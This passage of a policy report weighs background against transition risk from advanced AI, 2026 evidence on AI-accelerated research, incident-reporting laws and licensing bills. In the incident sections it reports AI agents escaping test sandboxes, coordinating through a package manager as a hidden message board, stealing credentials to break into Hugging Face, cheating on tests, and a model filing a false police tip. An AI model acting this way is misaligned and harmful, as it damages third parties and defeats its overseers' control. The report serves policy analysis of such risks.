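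The choice of time window can hide either risk. Gan counts hazard only until AI outperforms top human experts. This in effect assumes that the danger then ends, so his total omits any background risk from those systems in later years. A window can also end just before the most dangerous transitions. In his scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. Someone looking only at the first 15 months would find a risk of about 29 percent instead of 75 percent, and would see no benefit in a safeguard ready for month 16.

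A single act can also create a lasting danger. A thief can copy a model's weights in one night, and criminals can then misuse the copy for years, as they can with openly published weights. Suppose the chance of theft is 10 percent, and a stolen copy would carry a background risk of catastrophe of 0.1 percent a month for 60 months. Preventing the theft would then lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points. Counting only the month of the theft would put the benefit at 0.01 points, about sixty times too low.

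## Whether advanced AI arrives in discrete steps

The day-after question assumes that there is a day after, meaning a moment when a new model comes into use and the world has moved from one condition to another. Some researchers doubt that advanced AI will bring any such moment. Capabilities may rise along a smooth curve, or the harm may come from AI spreading slowly through society instead of from any one model. A government that prepares for a single dangerous transition would then be preparing for the wrong thing. (Background risk here again means the risk from AI in use, unless the text mentions other causes.)

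### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, one superintelligent system abruptly causes the catastrophe. Ord has this route in mind when he treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On the accumulative route, many AI systems do smaller kinds of harm, none of which threatens humanity by itself. Together, these harms weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed makes it collapse permanently.

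Her example is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and faked recordings have left the public unable to agree on facts. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Mass surveillance has made people censor themselves and distrust their governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Faulty AI systems spread the disruption to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with domestic problems to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

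The scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached, and its weakest step is the last one, the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but economies recovered, so it provides little evidence about whether a collapse would be permanent.

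*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence without a collapse. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, they depend on people less. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seizing power, and even if each company or ministry that replaces people acts sensibly.

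Both accounts describe background risk, but with a hazard rate that can rise even when frontier capability doesn't. Suppose the rate starts at zero and rises by 0.001 percentage points every month. The first five years add about 0.018 to H, and the next five add about 0.054. Stopping the damage early is worth more than stopping it late because it lowers the rate in every later month. Pausing frontier capability wouldn't be enough, since companies and governments would keep adopting existing models.

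Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against a decisive catastrophe through central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and a coordinated emergency response. For an accumulative catastrophe, she instead recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and his co-authors propose measuring how much influence people still have over their economies and governments, and limiting how much of it passes to AI.

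### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a sudden transition is coming, but they are much less worried. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. One of their later posts is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

Their argument separates invention, innovation and diffusion, the three stages Narayanan lists in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. People and organisations then adopt the products and adapt their work to them, which takes much longer. Because there is a big gap between a model and a useful product, a jump in a model's test scores need not make its effects jump too.

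Their policy advice follows from this. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they would make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, rely on resilience against catastrophes, and avoid drastic interventions that assume superintelligence will be hard to control. Such interventions would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. In a LessWrong post of the same title, the critic accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies.

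Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals and schools, but a weaker reason to expect it in AI research. A developer can use its own model the day it is ready, without first turning it into a product or finding customers. For example, the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face in July 2026 was not a product and had no customers.

### The case for a step

A sudden transition could start in AI research, where each model can speed up work on the next. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, mentions economic models in which this feedback loop compresses many years of progress into months.

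Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Models are already good at that kind of work, so the loop in which AI improves AI doesn't depend on machines having brilliant ideas.

How sudden the result would be depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months, and each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before. The times (six months, three, one and a half, and so on) never add up to more than 12 months, so progress would become explosive within a year. If each year's worth instead takes 90 percent as long as the one before, ten years of progress takes about 39 months, which is very fast but leaves time to test models and change laws along the way.

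Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the present acceleration compounds, though she calls the extrapolation naive. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow this acceleration. So could AI's lack of judgment about which problems are worth working on, an area where Anthropic says people still have the advantage. The company thinks a stall is unlikely.

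Even an explosion of this kind would consist of many small advances, so it would be a step only relative to how long people take to respond. A six-month transition would be sudden for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law, even though an engineer who tests models every week would see it as gradual.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The company released the estimate with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The rise is steep, but Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people still supervised the work.

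AI's share of the work also differs from how much it speeds the work up. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people lead.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended research tasks to test how well models choose experiments, a skill researchers call taste. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks, with at least two on each, and the best attempt on each task was the human standard. The strongest of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computation than the experts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost per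 attempt.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only eight tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The study found a break in the trend on one of two measures. The computing advantage of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no break. The two measures can diverge if extra computation raises scores only slightly, because matching a slightly better score then takes a lot more computation.

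The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

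The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

From outside the company, progress in 2026 looked more like a jump. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, suggests that the model may simply have been larger than its predecessors, in which case progress might slow again. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the single jump appears only in the public models. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the data show a steadier acceleration. A regulator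 who sees only public releases may therefore mistake the timing of releases for a jump in progress.

On balance, the evidence fits a steepening curve better than a sudden break or the old pace. It comes mainly from one company and covers less than a year. Because it concerns research, it doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor about the rest of the economy. It also doesn't settle what happens next. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

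### Many small steps

Suppose developers make two small advances a month, and each carries a 0.05 percent risk of catastrophe. Together they look like a steady hazard rate of 0.1 percent a month. If background risk adds another 0.1 percent, the total is 0.2 percent a month, and nobody could tell from the total alone how much comes from each source. As in Gan's formula, only the risk from the advances depends on the pace of progress, so the two sources come apart when that pace changes:

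| Source of the 0.2 percent | Rate if progress stops | Rate if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Half from each | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Small advances only | 0% | 0.4% |

Transition risk can therefore exist without a visible step. It is the part of the risk that stops accumulating when progress stops, however small the advances are. In the half-and-half case, 120 advances over 60 months contribute 0.06 to H, and background risk contributes another 0.06, which gives an 11.3 percent probability of catastrophe. A one-year halt in the middle adds 0.012 to the background contribution and leaves the contribution from advances unchanged. This raises the probability to 12.4 percent, unless people use the year to make the remaining advances or the existing models safer.

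An advance can also raise the background risk permanently. If each advance adds 0.001 percentage points to the monthly background risk, that added risk accumulates to match the advance's one-off risk after 50 months. After 120 advances, the monthly background risk is 0.12 points higher, and stopping progress doesn't lower it.

### Risk per transition or risk per century

Nuclear weapons followed this pattern, and they were the main example in an Effective Altruism Forum exchange about how to describe existential risk. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had compared a dangerous transition to putting up a sail on a boat, where the sailors might fall in while they do it but are much safer afterwards. A commenter called titotal objected, siding with the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that existential risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Inventing nuclear weapons was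 certainly a transition, titotal wrote, but the weapons became a permanent risk that rises and falls with world politics. The commenter asked why later technologies should be different.

Cotton-Barratt agreed about nuclear weapons but thought that most of the risk from AI comes from the transition. He defended the sail with an example in which putting it up carries a 50 percent risk, there is no other danger, and nobody knows when the attempt will come. On his assumptions, the chance of an attempt in the next century is one in three, so the risk for that century is about 17 percent. The risk falls smoothly in later centuries and is still about 0.01 percent 100 centuries out. A table of risks per century would make this look like a slowly fading background risk, even though the risk per transition is 50 percent however uncertain the date is.

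The example shows why risk per transition can be the clearer unit, but it assumes that the danger ends once the sail is up. Titotal asked why society might not instead settle at a risk of about 1 percent. If that means 1 percent a century, humanity would have an even chance of surviving about 6,900 years. Cotton-Barratt accepted that this could happen, and that a gradual fall in risk would have the same effect as a successful transition. He argued that a very long future requires reaching a very low-risk arrangement, so it matters whether there is any chance of getting there.

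For AI policy, the disagreement is about what the world will be like after the transition. If the new systems are safe and help prevent other catastrophes, a policy that gets the world through the transition has achieved most of its purpose. If powerful and dangerous models remain in many hands, as nuclear weapons have, policies against background risk have to continue indefinitely.

### What survives of the distinction

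If AI research is about to squeeze years of progress into months, the distinction between ongoing risk and the risk of a one-off transition holds. The practical difficulty is that safeguards for the transition have to be ready before anyone can be sure it has begun. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

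If progress comes in many small advances, the standstill question still applies, but the day-after question has no single date to refer to. An analyst can instead ask how much a policy lowers the risk from each further gain in capability. Developers can also deliberately make gradual progress happen in steps. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Pachocki of OpenAI for "common limits" that companies would not cross until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would depend partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Because later training can add abilities without changing that measure, a dangerous advance could stay within a limit based on that measure alone.

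Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative route and Kulveit's disempowerment, most of the danger is background risk. The distinction between background and transition risk is then useful mainly as a warning that halting frontier capability would leave the danger growing. Slowing the adoption of existing models in courts, armies or financial markets could reduce it. The standstill question can't be used to rank the useful policies, because nearly all of them fall in the same class. To rank them, an analyst has to estimate how quickly each kind of damage builds up and whether anyone can reverse it.

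If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, transition risk is small because society has time to adapt to each product as it spreads. Policies against misuse and accidents would still pass the standstill question. A costly measure whose only benefit is to make the arrival of superintelligence safer would reduce risk very little. How much to spend on such a measure therefore depends on how likely the reader thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are to be wrong.

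## Incident reporting and society's defences

Incident reporting and defensive measures mainly lower background risk, the risk from AI in use. Both would help even if AI progress stopped today, because current models already cause incidents and people already misuse them. They are therefore worth having whether or not advanced AI arrives in a single step. However, incidents can only be reported after something has gone wrong.

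### From an incident to a fix

An incident can make people safer only if people notice it, report it, work out why it happened, and get the fix to everyone with the same problem. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only 41 percent of the time.

Improving the weakest link helps most. Suppose people notice only 20 percent of incidents, and each of the other links works 80 percent of the time. About 10 percent of incidents then lead to a fix that reaches everyone. If people noticed twice as many incidents, this would rise to 20 percent, but if they reported every incident they noticed, it would rise only to 13 percent. Laws on incident reporting mostly concern the second link, but in the two best-documented cases of 2026 much of the trouble came before it.

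### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, often without internet access. In spring 2026, models in these sandboxes could still install software through Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted internally and that had its own limited internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note in Artifactory on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26, an agent got Artifactory to send a request to the internet on its behalf. Agents shared such methods through more notes, using Artifactory as a message board.

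A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who later led the response didn't know how much it mattered. On July 4, heavy activity by the agents took Artifactory offline. The security team closed one security hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. A day later, agents used two previously unknown software flaws to steal credentials and run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Most agents already had the right answers by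 then, but they kept going because they had read the test's public code and expected the grader to check their method as well. OpenAI's own grader didn't check it, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's first alert came on July 19, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access.

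OpenAI could have caught this sooner if it had been running its automated monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The monitors it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in this kind of training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

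### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and called the real-world impact minimal.

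Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders and filled it in as though it might have information about a killing. The tip went into the spam folder, and no investigator saw it.

Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days after the tip to discover the incident and another nine to notify the police, so a legal deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have shortened the delay by only six days.

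Affected organisations often don't notice incidents either. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records all along. In July, Anthropic disclosed three earlier intrusions by Claude models into real companies' systems, and Fortune (2026) reports that none of the victims had detected them. In one, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application.

Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic found those three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Simply preparing for an outside review therefore exposed a gap in the company's own search.

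Outside testers can also report incidents themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report in August on its own test of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### What the law requires

Three laws set most of the reporting duties for frontier models:

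| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, to a state office | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
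| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the European AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

(The EU Act also has separate reporting rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software, which don't bear on these two cases.)

California's law does cover internal use. The official incident form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Large developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

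The bigger obstacle is how severe an incident must be to count. Loss of control counts when it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, which in this law means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Harm on that scale is far short of a catastrophe as this report uses the word, but neither the break-in nor the false tip came close to it.

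The statute's one category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely outmanoeuvred it, and whether a hacking test is designed to provoke an escape. The false tip almost certainly doesn't qualify. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model and may not meet the law's definition of a frontier model, in which case California encourages reports but doesn't require them.

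In Europe, the main obstacle is the exemption for research, testing and development before a model is put on the market or into service. The prototype responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in was never put on the market, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, had been released. The break-in might also fall short of the EU's severity threshold. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident database, classes it as a disruption of critical infrastructure. But the EU's definition requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible, and Hugging Face recovered.

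These gaps matter because a model can be more dangerous in testing than after release. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that adding the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could lower the rate more than a hundredfold.

Two bills in Congress would extend reporting further into internal use, and Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend similar legislation in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and to state whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that can, without prompting, substantially speed up or automate AI research. Reports on these models could warn a government of an approaching transition before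 anything had gone wrong.

### What aviation learned from near misses

In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

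The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use it to report their own mistakes and close calls. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes identifying details before publishing some of the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

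The FAA says the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, while airlines and regulators worked together to find and fix common causes of accidents. Better aircraft and new rules contributed to the fall, so nobody can say how much of it came from incident reporting.

Collecting reports doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined a little more than three years of data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It found 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. On 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA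 had this data before the collision but hadn't moved the helicopter route.

California's system will probably be less useful for learning than NASA's. Brookings notes that companies report on themselves to the state, and that the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The state will publish an annual summary from 2027, but CalMatters (2025) notes that it will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models pose a threat. NASA anonymises its reports too, but pilots still learn from them because they describe what happened. California's summary will be aggregated as well as anonymised, and another developer couldn't learn from a count of loss-of-control incidents that agents can use a package manager as a message board.

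Fixes for ordinary software flaws already spread fairly well. OpenAI (2026) reported the flaws in Artifactory to the company that makes it, which can repair them for all its customers. No single company can do the same for a faulty way of running tests. Anthropic's four intrusions happened because an evaluation partner had mistakenly left tests connected to the internet. OpenAI has disclosed that a similar mistake at Irregular, one of its testing contractors, let OpenAI's models reach the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic built after its incidents that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has built its own alarms. Smaller developers would benefit from both designs, but no law requires either company to share them.

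### When no smaller failure comes first

Incident reporting lowers risk only when people survive the early failures and can learn from them. Suppose that 1 percent of failures of a certain kind are catastrophic and the rest are harmless. If it takes 20 failures before every developer has a fix, the probability that at least one of them is catastrophic is 18 percent. Learning fast enough to need only five failures cuts that to 5 percent. But if the first failure of its kind is always catastrophic, even perfect reporting doesn't help, because nobody is left in a position to use the report.

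Reporting can therefore help with a one-off transition only if smaller failures of the same kind come first. The 2026 incidents are some evidence that they do. OpenAI traced the break-in partly to cheating on tests and to persistence on impossible tasks. It found that related behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Anthropic also describes most of the cases in its October report as persistence. Both companies have changed their training in response, which could make later models safer.

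The agents also wrote down much of what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before the attack went ahead. A more capable model with a hidden aim might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, so there would be no earlier incidents to report. Training could even make this problem worse if it taught a model to avoid visible signs of misbehaviour without removing the cause. The smaller failures that developers see may therefore come mostly from models that are bad at hiding them.

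An incident can also lower transition risk by changing a company's plans. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. How much this lowers the risk depends on what OpenAI learns from its tests before it proceeds.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

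For misuse, the hazard rate is roughly the number of serious attempts a month, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that a success grows into a catastrophe. Restrictions on a model mostly reduce the number of attempts made with that model. Defences such as fixing security flaws in software instead make attempts less likely to succeed, whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weights one.

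The same applies to screening DNA orders. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which check who the customer is and compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Someone who has used AI to design a pathogen still needs the physical material. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators used AI to redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. An update they developed with the software's makers caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore adapt, but a buyer can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

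Backup systems and early detection of outbreaks limit the damage after an attack has succeeded. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner means one-sixteenth as many people are infected when the response begins. Backup power and manual controls keep hospitals and water supplies running during a cyberattack, which can prevent the chain of failures in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

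In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for institutions with federal research funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders and verify customers. It also proposed a centre through which companies and agencies would share information about AI-related security threats. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, go further in their 2026 recommendations. They want the National Security Agency to help make networks and software harder to attack, and to build a system for tracking AI-driven attacks across companies. If automated AI research becomes too dangerous, they want developers to move staff and compute from it to society's defences, safety research and wider use of existing AI.

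Delay in building defences adds risk steadily. If background risk is 0.2 percent a month and a set of defences would halve it, each month of delay adds 0.001 to H. A year's delay adds 0.012, which raises the probability of catastrophe by at most about 1.2 percentage points.

### Against a system that outmatches its defenders

People often recommend several layers of defence because each will catch some of what the others miss. If three layers each stop 90 percent of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But a system much more capable than its defenders could look for a way past all three, and if it found one, the layers would fail together. The agents at Hugging Face used flaws that nobody had known about, so promptly installing every available patch would not have kept them out. They were also far from superintelligent, which supports Soares's doubts about security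 measures.

Better defences might still have slowed those agents, which began with credentials that anyone could have found online. Hugging Face did detect and stop the intrusion. Many dangerous attackers will also be people using models somewhat behind the frontier. OpenAI expects other models, including ones anyone can download, to match its own models' hacking ability soon, so it gives selected security teams early access to find weaknesses first. Their head start ends when the other models catch up, but the repairs they make before then will still protect systems afterwards.

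If an AI system would outmatch society's defences, the best argument for those defences is that they make it safer to wait before building it. Suppose that background risk is 0.2 percent a month, that a successful transition would end it, and that a year's preparation would lower the risk of the transition from 10 percent to 8. Waiting a year then adds 0.024 to H through background risk and removes 0.022 through preparation, so H rises slightly. If defences have already halved the background risk, the year adds only 0.012, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. The defences would then make the transition safer even if they stopped none of the new system's attacks, provided that developers used the year to prepare.

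## Licensing and staged deployment

Licensing and staged deployment control the move to a more capable model, so they can lower transition risk directly. How much they lower it depends on when the checks happen. Many proposals require a check only when a developer releases a model to the public, and by then the developer may have been using it for months. (Background risk again means the risk from AI in use, unless the text mentions other causes.)

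### What a regulator can approve

A regulator can require approval before a developer trains a model, before its staff use the model, or before outsiders get access to it.

Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator has to judge from the planned compute, the behaviour of earlier models and the developer's security. It will sometimes be wrong, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. But refusing a licence at this point prevents every risk from that model, including theft, misuse and loss of control.

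Evaluators can test the finished model before internal use, while very few people have access to it. Testing at this stage matters most for loss of control and seizures of power, since both can begin with internal use.

Evaluators have more evidence by the time of release, because the company's staff have used the model for real work. But refusing a license at that stage mainly lowers the ongoing risk of misuse by outsiders, because the company can keep using the model internally.

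The events of July 2026 illustrate the gap. OpenAI had first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. The Center for American Progress quotes a July 8 Axios report that the Trump administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Two days later, an agent in OpenAI's own tests found the credentials for the Hugging Face break-in. An unreleased prototype carried out most of that break-in. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other advocacy groups in asking the Senate to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

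A check also has to be able to stop a model's release. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would make developers submit each new model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation would lower risk only if CAISI finished it on time and the developer chose to act on the findings. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

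### The bills in Congress and the EU's powers

Licensing was out of favour for several years. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, before the federal government turned against regulation that might slow AI development. By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals before it, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

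**The FRONTIER Act**, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. She has revised it since July, when the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) set out how it would work. In that version, the largest developers have to hire a licensed outside verifier, which assesses whether their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. (Catastrophic here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.)

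Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development must hire a verifier. A laboratory that spent that much but sold almost nothing would be exempt, even if it used a frontier model internally every day. The July version also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a more efficient developer might reach the same capability with fewer.

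The July bill's emergency powers go further and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, argues that the bill would let the government see a great deal but act only on large events. Under licensing, by contrast, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough before proceeding. That difference matters most for transition risk, because it is hard to prove that a danger is imminent when nobody has used the model yet.

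**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, is a full licensing law. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checks. Because the approval applies to release, it mostly lowers the ongoing risk of misuse. It lowers transition risk only if the danger begins when a model is widely used.

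**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs also promises civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

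Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had its own powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The AI Act also lets it ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Companies don't need approval to put a model on the market, and the Commission acts afterwards, so this is not licensing. The Act's research exemption may also exclude training and much internal use from these powers.

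| Provision | Where it appears | Risk it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before internal use | SAFE | Transition |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE | Transition, if people use the time to learn |
| Required human oversight of AI research | SAFE | Transition |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Background (misuse) |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | SAFE | Background |
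| Ongoing assessment by outside verifiers | FRONTIER | Both, if someone acts on the findings |
| Emergency orders covering development and internal use | FRONTIER (July version) | Both, once someone has recognised the danger |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model on the market | EU AI Act | Background |

### How far a test can lower the risk

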